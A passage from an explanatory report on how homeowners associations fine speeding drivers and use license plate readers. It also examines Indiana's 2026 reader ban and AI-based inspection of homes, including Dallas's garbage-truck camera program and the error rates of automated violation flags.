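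The statute's separate $1,000 limit on total fines applies to a continuing violation, such as a boat left in a driveway for weeks and fined at $100 a day, and the governing documents can raise that limit too. Speeding lasts only seconds, so five speeding trips would normally be five violations with five fines. The statute's wording suggests that ten unpaid $100 fines can't be added together to support a lien, because it refers to "a fine" of less than $1,000 and each of the ten is such a fine, though an association might argue otherwise. Even for a single fine of $1,000, lawyers have disagreed about whether the governing documents must also authorize the lien, and Naples Daily News' *Are Fines for Speeding Legal?* reported before the 2022 legislative session that no appeal court had decided the point.

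The association has to sue to collect from someone who refuses to pay, as CCFJ's *Homeowners' Associations Education* emphasizes. CCFJ is a Florida group that campaigns for homeowners against associations. The loser pays the winner's reasonable legal fees, which can easily come to many times $125. Going to court over such a small sum is therefore a large risk for an association with a faulty notice or an owner with a weak defense.

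The association has cheaper options against its own members. Once a fine is more than 90 days overdue, the board can suspend the owner's right to vote and to use the pool or clubhouse. It must approve the suspension at a properly announced meeting, but it doesn't have to hold another hearing. It can't stop owners or tenants from driving to their homes or parking there.

### Whether a visitor owes anything

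Suncoast Searchlight reports that Laurel Oak fines anyone who drives through. This includes visitors, who have not signed anything agreeing to the covenants that owners accept when they take title. Section 720.305 partly supports the practice, because it requires a member's tenants, guests and "invitees" to follow the rules and lets an association fine or sue them. A plumber on his way to a customer's house would normally count as an invitee. The statute gives the association no clear power to fine someone who follows another car through the gate by mistake, because no member invited that person.

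The statute is also unclear about whether a guest has a right to a hearing. An association must notify both the guest and the owner before fining a guest, but the notice concerns "the parcel owner's right to a hearing." Only owners have an express right to attend by telephone. A fair committee would hear the guest as well, since the guest may be the only one who knows what happened.

| Check | Owner | Owner's guest |
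|---|---|---|
| Reason | The notice must describe the violation | The same, if the association fines the guest directly |
| Evidence | No automatic right to the photograph, but a member can ask to inspect the association's records, usually within 10 business days | No right as a member to inspect records |
| Human decision | A committee majority must approve | The same committee, with no express right to be heard |
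| Independent review | A court | A court, most likely only if the association sues |
| Remedy | The committee can reject the fine, or a court can cancel it and award legal fees | The same, though the association may try to keep the car out |

Proptia's notices include the image, so an association that uses them gives drivers more evidence than Florida requires.

Section 720.305 does not let an association suspend the use of roads that provide access to someone's home. The association may therefore lack the power to bar a visitor's car from returning, although Suncoast Searchlight's sources thought it could. To turn away an owner's guest, a board would need authority from another source, such as the covenants.

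Associations often avoid the difficulty by charging the host. Consumerist's *HOA Installs Radar, Issues Speeding Tickets* (2012) described a Colorado association that gave a visitor's ticket to the homeowner being visited. *Traffic Violations in HOAs*, a guide for California associations, recommends the same approach. Florida's statute also lets an association fine a member for an invitee's breach. Hosts have far more to lose by ignoring a fine than guests do, but the result is harsh on a homeowner whose delivery driver was speeding.

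To charge a driver with no host, the association would have to argue that entering past a sign amounts to agreeing to pay. The UK Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015). Barry Beavis had overstayed the two free hours at a Chelmsford retail park by 56 minutes, and the court held that prominent signs had created a contract. It upheld the £85 charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces and the sum was not out of proportion to that interest. American courts usually ask whether an agreed sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss, which is hard to show when a speeding car has hit nobody. A sign that gives only the speed limit would also be a poor basis for a contract to pay $125. The UK Parliament passed a law in 2019 requiring an official code for private parking, but ministers withdrew the code in 2022 after parking companies challenged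 it, and they consulted on a new one in 2025. The trade bodies' own 2024 code caps most charges at £100, and drivers can appeal to a service that is outside the parking company but funded by the industry. Parking companies can also get the name of a car's keeper from the government licensing agency.

### Where the power to fine comes from

American courts have disagreed about whether a private association can fine anyone without a statute authorizing it. In *Unit Owners Association of Build America-1 v. Gillman* (1982), a Virginia condominium association fined owners who kept garbage trucks on the property. Virginia's Supreme Court found nothing in the state's condominium act that let an association levy fines. It regarded fining as a power of government, which a private body could not give itself in its bylaws. The legislature later authorized penalties, including the $10 penalties Foldvary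 was subject to.

In *Fining for Speeding?*, CCFJ's founder, Bergemann (2025), cites the Virginia decision and one from Rhode Island as rulings that association fines violate the US Constitution. That overstates the Virginia decision, which depended heavily on the state's statute not expressly granting associations the power to fine. Florida's legislature has expressly granted that power, and neither decision binds Florida's courts.

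Bergemann's argument has a stronger version. If fining is a government power, a legislature may not be free to delegate it to a private board, at least without the safeguards that bind a court. But a judge who accepted this would have to treat associations as governments for at least one purpose, and courts have been reluctant to do that since *Marsh*.

An Illinois court reached the opposite conclusion in *Poris*, a speeding dispute at a development called Lake Holiday. It saw no logic in letting an association build and maintain private roads but not enforce traffic rules on them. That reasoning is persuasive for owners, who share the cost of the roads and can vote on the rules, but less so for visitors, who can do neither.

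Florida's legislature could also withdraw associations' power to fine. One bill proposed before its 2022 session would have done this, and another would have barred associations from securing fines with liens. The statute still grants both powers.

### Liability, police and revenue

Associations have a serious safety argument. In a television report that CCFJ republished, the president of the Andros Isle association in West Palm Beach said that cars had hit two residents in one year and a third the following January. The board had tried police monitoring and discussed speed bumps before it turned to camera fines.

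Board members also worry about lawsuits. Scott Petersen, a Sarasota association attorney, told Suncoast Searchlight that an association would be liable if a speeding car hit someone, and that cameras show it is doing something. Hyman argues more narrowly that a board may be liable if it knows about persistent speeding and ignores it. This is more convincing, because an accident alone doesn't make a road's owner responsible. An association also doesn't have to enforce the state's traffic code. Goede (2022), another lawyer's column, tells a Naples resident that this job belongs to state and local agencies. A board can still owe residents reasonable care on roads it owns, but it could meet that duty with speed bumps or better signs.

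Police can enforce traffic laws on private roads in Florida if the community arranges for it. Campbell Property Management, a Florida firm that runs associations, describes the process in *Is There an Autobahn in Your Association* (2018). The association supplies a map, a sworn statement that it owns the roads and an engineer's confirmation that its signs and speed limit meet state standards. One association on Longboat Key, near Sarasota, signed an agreement for police enforcement in 2022 and let it lapse, according to Cardinal's *Speeding enforcement in gated communities requires HOA permission*.

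Some boards prefer not to involve the police because police tickets have worse consequences. Cypress Head, in Parkland, turned down enforcement by the county sheriff, whose tickets put points on a license, and chose Traffic Logix cameras (Campbell Property Management's *Case Study Reduce Speeding in Your Large HOA*). A private fine may well be better for a driver who was speeding, but a driver who wasn't can at least contest a police ticket in a public court.

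Private fines can also cost more than public ones. Laurel Oak demanded $125 for driving 14 miles an hour over the limit. In Orlando's school zones, a camera ticket for going more than 10 miles an hour over is $100, with no points, and the city sent only warnings for the first six weeks of its 2026 program (City of Orlando's *School Zone Speed Cameras*).

Traffic Logix advertises reductions in speeding of as much as 91 percent in three months, according to Suncoast Searchlight. The company makes money from the cameras, and "as much as" describes a best case. A guide sponsored by the U.S. Department of Transportation reports that public cameras near New York City schools reduced speeding during school hours by 63 percent. It also reports a 17 percent fall in injuries from pedestrian crashes, which matters more than the number of tickets. The cameras at Laurel Oak probably slow traffic, but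 it is uncertain by how much.

Vendors also present fines as income. Traffic Logix suggests using them to fund other HOA programs and leases a camera for under $400 a month, which four paid fines of $100 would cover. Another vendor, TechPro Security, charges gated communities nothing upfront and takes a share of the fines. A vendor paid this way and an association that has budgeted for income from fines would both lose money if everyone slowed down, so both would have a reason to set the threshold low or approve doubtful cases.

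It is hard to tell how many associations fine drivers this way. Traffic Logix reports more than 400 HOA customers for its Guardian cameras. Hyman's column cites more than 5,000 communities, but that figure comes from Flock Safety, whose main product for neighborhoods is the license plate reader. Many of its customers use the readers to look for stolen cars and burglars rather than to fine speeders. In the Sarasota area, The Landings and Rosedale have programs like Laurel Oak's. Kevin Edwards, an attorney who represents more than 100 associations in the region, was surprised to hear of camera citations. He said most associations there pursue speeders only when they know who the driver is, as with a resident who keeps ignoring warnings.

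Edwards sees no privacy problem and thinks the committee hearing gives drivers due process. Petersen defends the cameras on liability grounds but is less comfortable about privacy. His own association records every car that comes and goes, and he told Suncoast Searchlight that nobody really understands how widely companies share the data. Bergemann expects the fines to enrich association attorneys and accuses boards of obeying the law only when it suits them.

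### Developments since August 2025

No Florida court appears to have ruled on Laurel Oak's fines since Suncoast Searchlight's August 2025 article. That doesn't show the fines are lawful, because few drivers would pay a lawyer to fight a $125 fine. Hyman warned that challenges could succeed in arbitration before the state's Department of Business and Professional Regulation. But according to hopb.co, the department handles HOA disputes over elections and recalls, while disputes over fines go to court. Florida's legislature chose not to create a regulator for HOAs.

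The law on fines hasn't changed either. Adams (2026), in *Review of the Outcome of the 2026 Legislative Session*, reports no significant amendments to the HOA statute. The most ambitious proposal was a House bill that would have let owners dissolve their associations and let local courts set up programs for association disputes. It passed the House 108–2 on March 5, 2026, and died in a Senate committee eight days later (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/CS/CS/HB 657*, 2025).

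*Florida House passes reforms on homeowners associations* (Jacksonville Today, 2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Juan Carlos Porras, as saying that hundreds or thousands of homeowners have "absolutely no recourse for unnecessary fines." That is an exaggeration for speeding fines, since a committee can reject them and a court can make the association pay the owner's legal fees. But an owner who loses before the committee has to go to court to get $125 back, and risks having to pay the association's legal fees.

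## License plate readers and Indiana's ban on their use by associations

Associations usually install license plate readers to help catch thieves rather than to fine residents, so a reader at a neighborhood's entrance can record the same car every day for years without anyone contacting its owner. Drivers fined at Laurel Oak, by contrast, get a letter. In 2026 Indiana barred homeowners associations from operating the readers. California allows them if the association protects the data and publishes a policy.

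### What a reader records and who can search it

A license plate reader takes still photographs, and software turns each plate into text that users can search by time and place. The photograph may also show the car's make, model and color, and sometimes the people inside, according to Ramsey's *Installing License Plate Readers in HOAs*, an explainer from the Community Associations Institute.

A resident who drives out and back twice a day through a single entrance generates four records a day, or 120 in 30 days. Together, these reveal far more than any one record, including when she goes to work and which nights she spends elsewhere. Her visitors' cars are in the same database, though a camera at the entrance can't record which house they went to.

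Flock Safety made the readers in all three disputes described below. Its equipment is in more than 6,000 communities, according to *HOA Surveillance Cameras May Raise New Questions for Home Buyers*, an article republished by the realtors' group GAAR. Even if all of these communities were associations, they would make up less than 2 percent of the country's 373,000 associations.

The photographs go to Flock's servers, where police may be able to search them along with those from other customers. In an update for California agencies, Flock Safety says that its customers own the data, choose which law enforcement agencies to share it with and can withdraw access later, and that the system logs each instance of sharing. But when Flock pitched its system to San Leandro, California, it listed access to cameras bought by HOAs and businesses among the benefits, so a police department can end up searching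 photographs from readers that its city council never voted on.

Associations differ widely in how they share plate data with police. In Paradise Cay, north of San Francisco, only two board members have local access, but the system also sends the data automatically to the county sheriff (The Ark's *Paradise Cay puts in private license-plate cams*). At one Savannah development, police have to ask the association for records.

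The software can also compare each plate with police lists, such as lists of stolen cars, and send an alert when it finds a match. Readers at Rough Hollow, an association in Lakeway, Texas, had alerted the police more than a dozen times before residents learned the cameras existed, according to NCJA's *Surveillance vendor targets HOAs giving police backdoor access*. If the software misreads a plate, officers may stop an innocent driver.

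Flock's staff may have access too. Its sales employees accessed cameras in Dunwoody, Georgia, including one in a children's gymnastics room, to demonstrate the technology to police departments elsewhere. Flock disputed how residents described this but confirmed that it happened (404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*). An association that buys Flock's plate readers is trusting the same company, although the Dunwoody cameras were ordinary video cameras.

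Flock deletes plate data after 30 days, according to an update from the Westfield HOA that My Neighborhood News reported. An association can choose a shorter period. Either limit offers little protection once police have saved a copy of the data for an investigation.

Associations can also offer Flock's Safe List. Residents register their cars, and the association's system doesn't keep photographs of those cars. The camera still has to read each plate to check it against the list, and Flock readers outside the neighborhood record the car as usual. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Ramsey that boards either didn't offer the list or found that few owners signed up. One good reason for a board to refuse is that a burglar may live in the neighborhood. Visitors and delivery drivers generally can't register, although they never agreed to the covenants.

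### Why there may be nothing to appeal

Reason, evidence, human decision, independent review and remedy are all checks on penalties, so they don't cover a search of plate records. Suppose a board president looks up the car of an owner who has been criticizing him. The board has decided nothing and sends no notice, so she has no hearing to attend or fine to contest, and she probably never finds out about the search.

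The search can still lead to a penalty later. If the president sees that a contractor's van arrived on a Sunday, when the rules forbid building work, he can send someone to take a photograph the following week. The notice would cite the Sunday work and include the photograph, but it would not have to mention the plate search. The owner therefore could not use the search to argue selective enforcement, meaning that the board looked for breaches only at her house.

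Most of the known abuse involves police. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November 2026 to end the city's Flock contract, around the time it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's 2026 report *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract, turn off ALPR*. In Pflugerville, Texas, public records requested by a resident showed that hundreds of outside agencies had been searching the city's data, and the council canceled its contract too (Petrovich, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*, 2026). A public records request also exposed the sales demonstrations in Dunwoody.

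Public records laws generally don't cover homeowners associations, so outsiders usually can't use them to request an association's search logs as they can with a police department's. The shortage of proven cases against HOA managers is therefore weak evidence that they behave better than police officers.

### Three disputes in August 2026

In August 2026, residents of three developments complained about new Flock license plate readers. The facts come mainly from ABC7 San Francisco's *Neighbors raise privacy concerns after Brentwood HOA installs Flock cameras* (2026), ABC13 Houston's *'It's an invasion of privacy'* (2026) and NBC Palm Springs' *Savannah HOA Flock Cameras Raise Privacy Questions* (2026).

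| | Shadow Lakes, Brentwood, California | Indigo Lake Estates, Texas | Sweetwater Station, Savannah, Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Four, at the entrances and exits | At all three entrances | Two, recording cars that enter and leave |
| Who approved them | The association, after its board held open forums | The association | The association, apparently under its general powers |
| Owner vote | None reported | None reported | None reported, and the documents don't require one for every security purchase |
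| Storage | 30 days | Seven days, or longer if police preserve the data | Not reported |
| Access | The association's management | Three or six agencies, depending on the page of the policy, according to a resident | The association, which may give data to police |

The Shadow Lakes association made the most effort to consult residents. Its board discussed the readers at open meetings between November 2025 and June 2026 and sent several newsletters. The association also cites a January survey in which residents named security as a major concern, but people can worry about theft without wanting every trip recorded. Many of the residents ABC7 San Francisco interviewed said they might have supported the cameras if they had known about them. The association acknowledges that some owners may have missed its messages.

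Brentwood is now seeking to revoke a permit for the system, which stands on public streets, according to GAAR. The article doesn't identify the permit, but it may be an encroachment permit, which Brentwood's city code requires for unusual uses of the public right-of-way. Lakeway had the Rough Hollow readers removed from its streets in 2021 (Community Impact's *Rough Hollow surveillance cameras to be removed from Lakeway city streets* (2021)). Both cities could act because the associations had put their cameras on city land. To act against the same cameras on a private road, a city would probably need an ordinance on private readers, which Brentwood's council also plans to discuss.

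The dispute in Brentwood is about who should control the data, since the city does not object to readers in general. Its council agreed in March 2025 to add 32 for the police (Contra Costa News' *Brentwood agrees to add 32 Flock license plate reader cameras* (2025)), and a year later the department told Mercury News reporter Sivanandam that it had "no intentions" of giving them up. Council member Jovita Mendoza, who had also questioned the police cameras, called the private ones mass surveillance and asked for guardrails.

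At Indigo Lake Estates, the association's policy prohibits using license plate readers to monitor residents or enforce association rules, though the association can presumably change that policy. Richard Weaver, a Houston-area lawyer, told ABC13 Houston that Texas associations generally don't have to notify residents before installing readers. Owners who object can try to vote out the board or amend the deed restrictions, which takes 67 percent of the vote unless the restrictions set a lower figure. At 67 percent, a ban in a development with 300 votes would need 201 of them, while three members of a five-person board could probably approve the cameras at one meeting.

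Sweetwater Station's documents don't mention plate readers, but they let the association manage common areas, buy equipment and hire vendors. A court would probably consider that enough to allow the readers. The association had posted an undated notice about the cameras on its website. Someone cut both cameras down, and police opened an investigation.

As of early December 2026, no final outcome appears to have been reported in any of the three disputes. City residents have often gotten a decision sooner. Ventura, California, voted 5–2 in November to end its contract and remove 23 cameras (Smith, 2026, *Ventura terminates contract with Flock, looks to ban future installation of ALPR's*). Canceling a city's contract would not by itself remove readers that associations there rent under their own contracts.

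### How well readers prevent crime

Supporters of license plate readers argue that police can do little about a burglary without a lead. Parsons and Matthews (2023), who each lead a Texas association, write in *Why our HOA Boards have chosen Flock Automatic Licenses Plate Reader Cameras* that license plates are the evidence police ask for most. Langley told Ramsey that he started Flock for a similar reason, and that its early cameras led to an arrest within 60 days.

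Cost is another argument for plate readers. Shadow Lakes was paying about $300,000 a year for security patrols and still had thefts. When Ramsey wrote some years ago, Flock's competitor Rekor charged about $45 a month to add plate reading to an existing camera, or $2,160 a year for four cameras. An association that replaced even a small part of its patrols with readers could save money even if crime did not fall.

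There is little evidence that the readers reduce crime. Brentwood's police told Sivanandam that their own readers help them solve crimes, recover stolen vehicles and locate suspects. The Rough Hollow readers contributed to two investigations of stolen building materials in six months. Readers probably do help detectives, but neither account shows how many of the cases police would have solved anyway. Neither measures deterrence, which most homeowners are hoping for. About two weeks after the Shadow Lakes system was fully installed, a resident reported a car stolen from home. The association mentioned the theft to show that it had a crime problem, but the theft also shows that the cameras did not deter that thief.

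A better test would compare similar places with and without readers. The criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues did this in 2011 in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions. They sent police cars with readers to randomly chosen crime hot spots and found no clear reduction in crime. A fixed camera at a neighborhood's only entrance might work better because thieves can't avoid it, or worse because they can use stolen plates.

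### California's conditions

California lets associations run readers on their private roads but regulates the data. The law firm Adams Stirling sets out the rules in *HOA License Plate Readers*. An association must secure the data, log who searches it and why, and publish a written policy. The policy must provide for periodic audits and state who may use the system and for what purposes, how long the association keeps the data, how it shares the data, and how it corrects errors.

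Under the statute, $2,500 is the minimum that a court may award in damages to a person harmed by a violation, so someone has to sue. Adams Stirling inaccurately describes it as a "fine" for each violation. A 2026 appeal ruling, *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*, made suing easier. A customer had sued a parking garage operator for having no published policy on its readers, and the trial court dismissed the case because he had not alleged any harm. The Court of Appeal held that he had adequately alleged harm from the missing policy. The same law covers associations.

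These rules would partly help the owner whose board president looked up her car. The president would have to record a purpose for his search, and an auditor might notice if he recorded an unauthorized one, such as checking on a critic. Members may inspect the policy and the vendor's contract, but according to Adams Stirling they have no right to the images. If the president entered "security" as his purpose, the owner would probably have to sue to find out more.

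### Indiana's ban

Since July 1, 2026, a homeowners association in Indiana "may not install, maintain, or operate" an automated license plate reader under the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1150* (2026). The ban also covers associations founded before that date, so they have to shut down existing systems. Ramsey's older article lists Maine, Arkansas and New Hampshire as states that prohibited private use of readers more generally.

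The act defines a reader as a camera designed to photograph a plate automatically and convert the image into data that a computer can compare with a database. A list of residents' plates is a database, so the definition seems to cover a camera used only to open the gate for residents. It would also cover a speed camera that matches plates by software. If a manager reads the plate off the photograph and types it in, the camera is arguably not a reader.

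An association may allow a license plate reader on its property if a law enforcement agency, or someone acting on its behalf, installs it. Only law enforcement may have access to the images and data. The act doesn't specify who pays, so an association could perhaps fund a camera whose images it can't see. The act also doesn't mention vendors. Read literally, it would exclude a system whose manufacturer can open the images, as Flock's staff did in Dunwoody, though a court might treat the company as working for the police.

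This exception moves the records from a private government to a public one, which the Constitution binds. In October 2026 a federal judge held that a warrantless search of Flock data was unconstitutional and excluded the evidence, according to headlines collected by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns on such issues. In 2025 Brentwood's council heard Flock's position that a fixed camera captures a car on a public road at one moment and doesn't follow anyone. Whichever view prevails, the constitutional question would almost never arise when an association searches its own records for its own reasons.

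The ban's main weakness is that the chapter on license plate readers sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. An owner whose association kept its cameras running could probably ask a court to order them removed, but she would have to hire a lawyer first. The chapter also refers only to a "homeowners association," while the same act's chapter on flags uses a broader term that explicitly includes condominium associations. A condominium board could argue that the legislature deliberately left such associations out of the ban.

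A companion law, the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1155* (2026), lets the board of a very large association set speed limits and place stop signs on its private roads. The association must govern at least 1,500 lots and own at least 15 miles of private road. Police officers enforce the limits. The association can hire off-duty officers, who must wear a uniform or drive a marked car and may not enforce its other rules. Local police have no duty to patrol the roads. The pilot program expires on July 1, 2028.

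A driver stopped under this program would deal with an officer and could contest a ticket in a public court, which is more than Laurel Oak offers. But the act doesn't stop an association from fining speeders too. House Enrolled Act 1115, from the same session, lets every Indiana association impose fines if it first adopts a schedule of fines and sends written notice (Garver and Berkshire, *Legislature's overhaul expands housing supply, reins in HOAs*). Indiana has therefore made it easier for associations to fine people but has taken away one tool for identifying them.

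### Monitoring that Indiana's definition misses

The act exempts a security camera that "may incidentally capture the image of a license plate." Without that exemption, a camera above a clubhouse door might be illegal whenever a car parked in front of it. But Rekor's software can turn an ordinary security camera into a plate reader without changing how it looks, so residents could not tell by looking at it. An association that added the software would probably break the law, since reading plates would no longer be incidental.

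Newer cameras can identify a car without its plate, using its color, make, model and other features, according to the City of Lakewood's *Council Recap*, and some detect sounds such as gunshots or screeching tires. If only one household owns an orange pickup with a roof rack, searching for that description works about as well as searching for its plate. Indiana's definition covers only cameras designed to read plates, so it also leaves out face recognition and key fob records, which can reveal more about a person than a car does.

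Vendors increasingly sell these tools together. Berkeley's police oversight board, the PAB (2026), raised concerns about a plan to put plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones on a single Flock platform for the police. If an Indiana association bought a similar package, the plate readers would be the only part the act clearly barred it from using.

The ban is also limited to associations and their property, so several owners could apparently buy a reader together, put it in a front yard facing the road, and share the results with a friend on the board.

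Indiana's law is least useful against cameras that look for rule violations rather than cars, because they don't need to read license plates. Mike Schwab, whose company collects information about associations for home buyers, told the realtors' magazine that some associations now use AI to spot overgrown grass and trash cans left out too long, and that the software can generate a notice as soon as it detects a violation.

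## AI inspection of homes and automatic violation notices

Most covenants about a home's appearance concern things that anyone can see from the street, so associations have long sent a manager around by car to look for tall grass, peeling paint and boats in driveways. AI models can now compare a photograph of a front yard with the text of a rule, which is most of what that manager does. There is little evidence so far that any association uses them for the whole process, from photograph to fine. The closest example is a city, Dallas, Texas, whose garbage trucks began photographing homes in April 2026. By September, the city had issued 57 citations for problems the software had detected.

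### From a photograph to a letter

In *System and Method for Multi-Parcel HOA Covenant Violation Detection from Spherical Imagery*, Fenger proposes a way to inspect a whole development in a single drive. The proposal appeared on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website where inventors publish ideas, which helps keep others from patenting them. The abstract mentions no trial and no error rate.

Online routing services limit how many stops a route can have, so the method represents each street by its midpoint and plans one trip through all the midpoints. A camera on the car takes 360-degree pictures, and software records the car's location for each one.

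One such picture shows several homes, so the software looks up every lot within a set distance of the car. It also looks up each lot's covenants, because rules can differ between phases of a development. For example, the covenants for homes built in 2004 might allow wooden fences, while those for homes built in 2009 forbid them.

The picture and the rules then go into a multimodal language model, which can take in images as well as text. In one step, the model determines which lot each object is on and whether it breaks that lot's rules. For example, it flags a trash can in view on a lot where owners must store cans out of sight.

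The association would then follow its usual procedure. The owner gets a letter and a "cure period" in which to fix the problem. In Kuester's *Covenant Violations within your Community*, a management company describes its first letter as "simply a friendly reminder" of restrictions the owner agreed to. An owner who ignores the reminder can expect a formal notice, a hearing and a fine, then perhaps more fines and a lawsuit. Software could write and mail all of these letters.

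GPS error is one of several ways the method could go wrong. If the car's recorded position is off by five meters, a normal error for a phone's GPS, and the houses stand 20 meters from the car, the calculated direction to a house can be wrong by about 14 degrees. Neighboring houses whose centers are 18 meters apart are about 42 degrees apart as seen from the car, so the model would usually still pick the right house. But it could easily assign a trash can near the boundary to the wrong neighbor.

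A photograph also can't show that the association approved a purple front door in 2019. Unless someone adds that approval to the lot's rules, the model may flag the door on every drive. Because the model handles location and rules in a single step, a reviewer may not be able to tell which one caused a wrong flag.

### What associations use now

Mike Schwab's remark to the realtors' magazine is the best evidence that associations already inspect homes with AI. He may well be right, but the remark doesn't show how many associations do it or whether a person checks what the AI flags.

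Management companies use AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for office work. Vantaca, which sells such agents, reports that they had completed more than 5 million tasks for over 250 management companies by mid-2026. One customer in Washington, D.C., which manages more than 35,000 homes, cut its invoice processing time from about 200 hours a month to under 15 minutes. Vantaca's published results cover invoices, payments, email and research in governing documents, but not inspections.

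The research agent comes closest to enforcement. In a recorded demonstration, an owner asked about installing a fence, and in about five minutes the agent searched the association's documents, drafted a reply citing the relevant restriction and attached the application form. An agent that can do this could also draft a violation letter from a photograph of a fence.

Vantaca tells buyers that staff remain a bottleneck if software only recommends actions and staff have to approve them. Its invoice agent therefore posts routine entries itself, and people review only exceptions and amounts above a threshold. This is sensible for invoices because an accountant can correct a wrong entry later. If an association handled fines the same way, a $100 fine would probably fall below any threshold, and nobody would review it before the owner got the bill.

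Other companies' claims are vaguer. Community Association Management's *Covenant Enforcement* advertises a platform that "automates the violation inspection processes," but the features it lists, such as date stamps and a website where residents can report suspected violations, suggest that the software records what people have seen. Inframark, another management company, advertises regular onsite inspections with a picture of a human field inspector.

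### What a small error rate does to 1,000 homes

This example uses invented numbers. An association has 1,000 homes, and 5 percent of them are breaking a rule at any given time. Its software catches 95 percent of those breaches and wrongly flags 2 percent of the homes that comply.

| | One scan | Weekly scans for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 47.5 | 2,470 |
| Wrong flags | 19 | 988 |
| All flags | 66.5 | 3,458 |

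About 29 percent of the flags are wrong, although the software is right about 98 percent of the homes.

If owners contest a tenth of the year's flags and each hearing takes 15 minutes, the board needs about 86 hours of hearings, or 432 hours of volunteer time for a board of five. The industry estimates that each member volunteers about 40 hours a year, which gives five members 200 hours for all board work. The board would have to scan less often, hold shorter hearings or have someone check the flags before the letters go out.

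Who receives the 988 wrong flags depends on why the software makes mistakes. If the causes are random, such as shadows or a visitor's trailer, each compliant home has a 2 percent chance of a wrong flag in each scan. The chance of no wrong flags in 52 scans is 0.98 to the 52nd power, or 35 percent, so about two-thirds of compliant owners would get at least one a year. If the causes are permanent, like the purple door, the same 19 homes get a wrong flag every week. This is much worse for those owners but easier to fix, because one correction to a home's records would prevent 52 wrong flags a year.

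The share of wrong flags also rises as owners start to comply. If the letters reduce breaches to 1 percent of homes, each scan produces 9.5 correct flags and 19.8 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the flags are mistakes. A board that tested its software in the first month, when breaches were common, would overestimate how reliable it is.

A person who spent a minute on each flag could check one scan in a little over an hour and catch most of the mistakes. A reviewer who dismissed nine in ten of the wrong flags and none of the correct ones would reduce the wrong letters from 988 a year to about 99, or 4 percent of the letters sent. Real reviewers would probably do somewhat worse, because people who check software that is usually right tend to get used to agreeing with it.

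Published accuracy figures are hard to compare with this example because "accuracy" can mean the share of flags that were correct or the share of all homes that the software judged correctly. In a four-day pilot, the Dallas system flagged more than 3,000 potential violations with about 95 percent accuracy, according to Kurrant's *Dallas to deploy AI-enabled cameras on sanitation vehicles for code enforcement*. If 95 percent of the flags were correct, about 150 were wrong. In the invented association, software that correctly judged 95 percent of homes with violations and 95 percent of homes without them would produce 47.5 correct flags and 47.5 wrong ones.

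### Inspection by garbage truck in Dallas

Dallas has 100 camera units on 50 trucks that collect brush and bulky trash. The trucks are meant to cover the city about every 30 days. Software from City Detect, an Alabama company, looks for conditions such as illegal dumping, graffiti and structural decay, and gives each flagged property a "blight score" from 1 to 4.

*Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns* (Grace L., 2026) summarizes the fullest figures, which come from the local station NBC 5. In four months, the software flagged possible violations at more than 21,000 addresses. The city sent about 3,700 courtesy notices, opened roughly 300 further cases and issued the 57 citations at 34 properties. *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices* (Brown, 2026) gives a similar count.

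In Dallas, about 18 percent of flagged addresses received a letter and about one in 600 received a citation, which suggests that people are filtering what the software finds. The remaining flags weren't necessarily mistakes, since city staff may have considered some of the problems trivial or not yet reached them.

According to *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026), code enforcement staff review the flags in City Detect's portal, where they can sort them by severity, location and type of problem, and decide whether to send a notice, take another step or do nothing. A citation can follow if the problem remains, sometimes after an inspector visits. Popular AI points out that the software still affects who gets cited, because it helps determine which properties staff look at first. At a council briefing in August 2025, officials discussed concentrating on properties that scored 3 or 4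 and sending educational notices to those that scored 1 or 2.

The courtesy notices are confusing. City Manager Kimberly Bizor Tolbert wrote that such a notice "is not a warning or a violation." But according to Grace L., one letter listed "violations identified," asked the owner to correct them promptly and warned of a possible citation. An owner who got that letter by mistake would have good reason to worry, even though the city had not penalized her and she had no citation to contest.

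Dallas's program is cheap for the number of problems it finds. The contract costs $852,000 a year, which works out to about $14 for each address flagged over four months (City of Dallas' *Follow-Up Responses to November 17, 2025, Quality of Life, Arts and Culture* (2025)). The city also expects inspectors to spend less time driving around to look for problems (City of Dallas' *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025)). Huntsville, Alabama, made a similar argument for the same vendor's system. About 3,600 of its 8,500 citations in 2024 were for overgrown vegetation, which took up almost all of inspectors' time in peak season and kept them away from dangerous buildings (Axios' *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight* (2025)).

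Lower-income owners may bear most of the burden. The zip codes with the most flags were concentrated in the city's poorer southern part, according to Gizmodo's *Big Brother on Wheels*. *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods* (Corning, 2026) relays NBC 5's finding that the citations fall disproportionately on homeowners who may not be able to afford repairs. This could happen even if the software treated every house alike, because fixing a sagging porch costs money. The same could happen in an association where some owners are retired and others have just remodeled.

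Dallas also does not give the police direct access to the pictures, and the software blurs faces and license plates. In Stockton, California, whose council also approved City Detect's system, code enforcement is a branch of the police department, CBS News reported.

### Due process for a Dallas homeowner

Dallas is a public government, so it owes people due process before it takes their money. Courts decide how much process is due using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to produce mistakes, how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. The software's error rate would count directly under this test, so an owner would have a strong case if 29 percent of flags were wrong and the city sent citations without checking them. An owner in a private association generally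 can't invoke the test.

A Dallas owner has 31 days to answer a citation. She meets an assistant city attorney and can then request a full hearing before a hearing officer. She can have the inspector attend only if she asks in writing at least five days ahead (Dallas Municipal Court's *Civil Citations Contesting*). That right matters more when the case began with a camera, since she can ask the inspector whether anyone saw the problem in person.

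A Dallas homeowner who loses her case can appeal to the municipal court. To avoid paying during the appeal, she has to post a bond for twice the total of the penalties, fees and court costs, so if she owes $300, the bond is $600. She also risks more than an association member usually does. The city can seek up to $1,000 per day for each violation, according to Dallas Municipal Court's *Civil Citations*.

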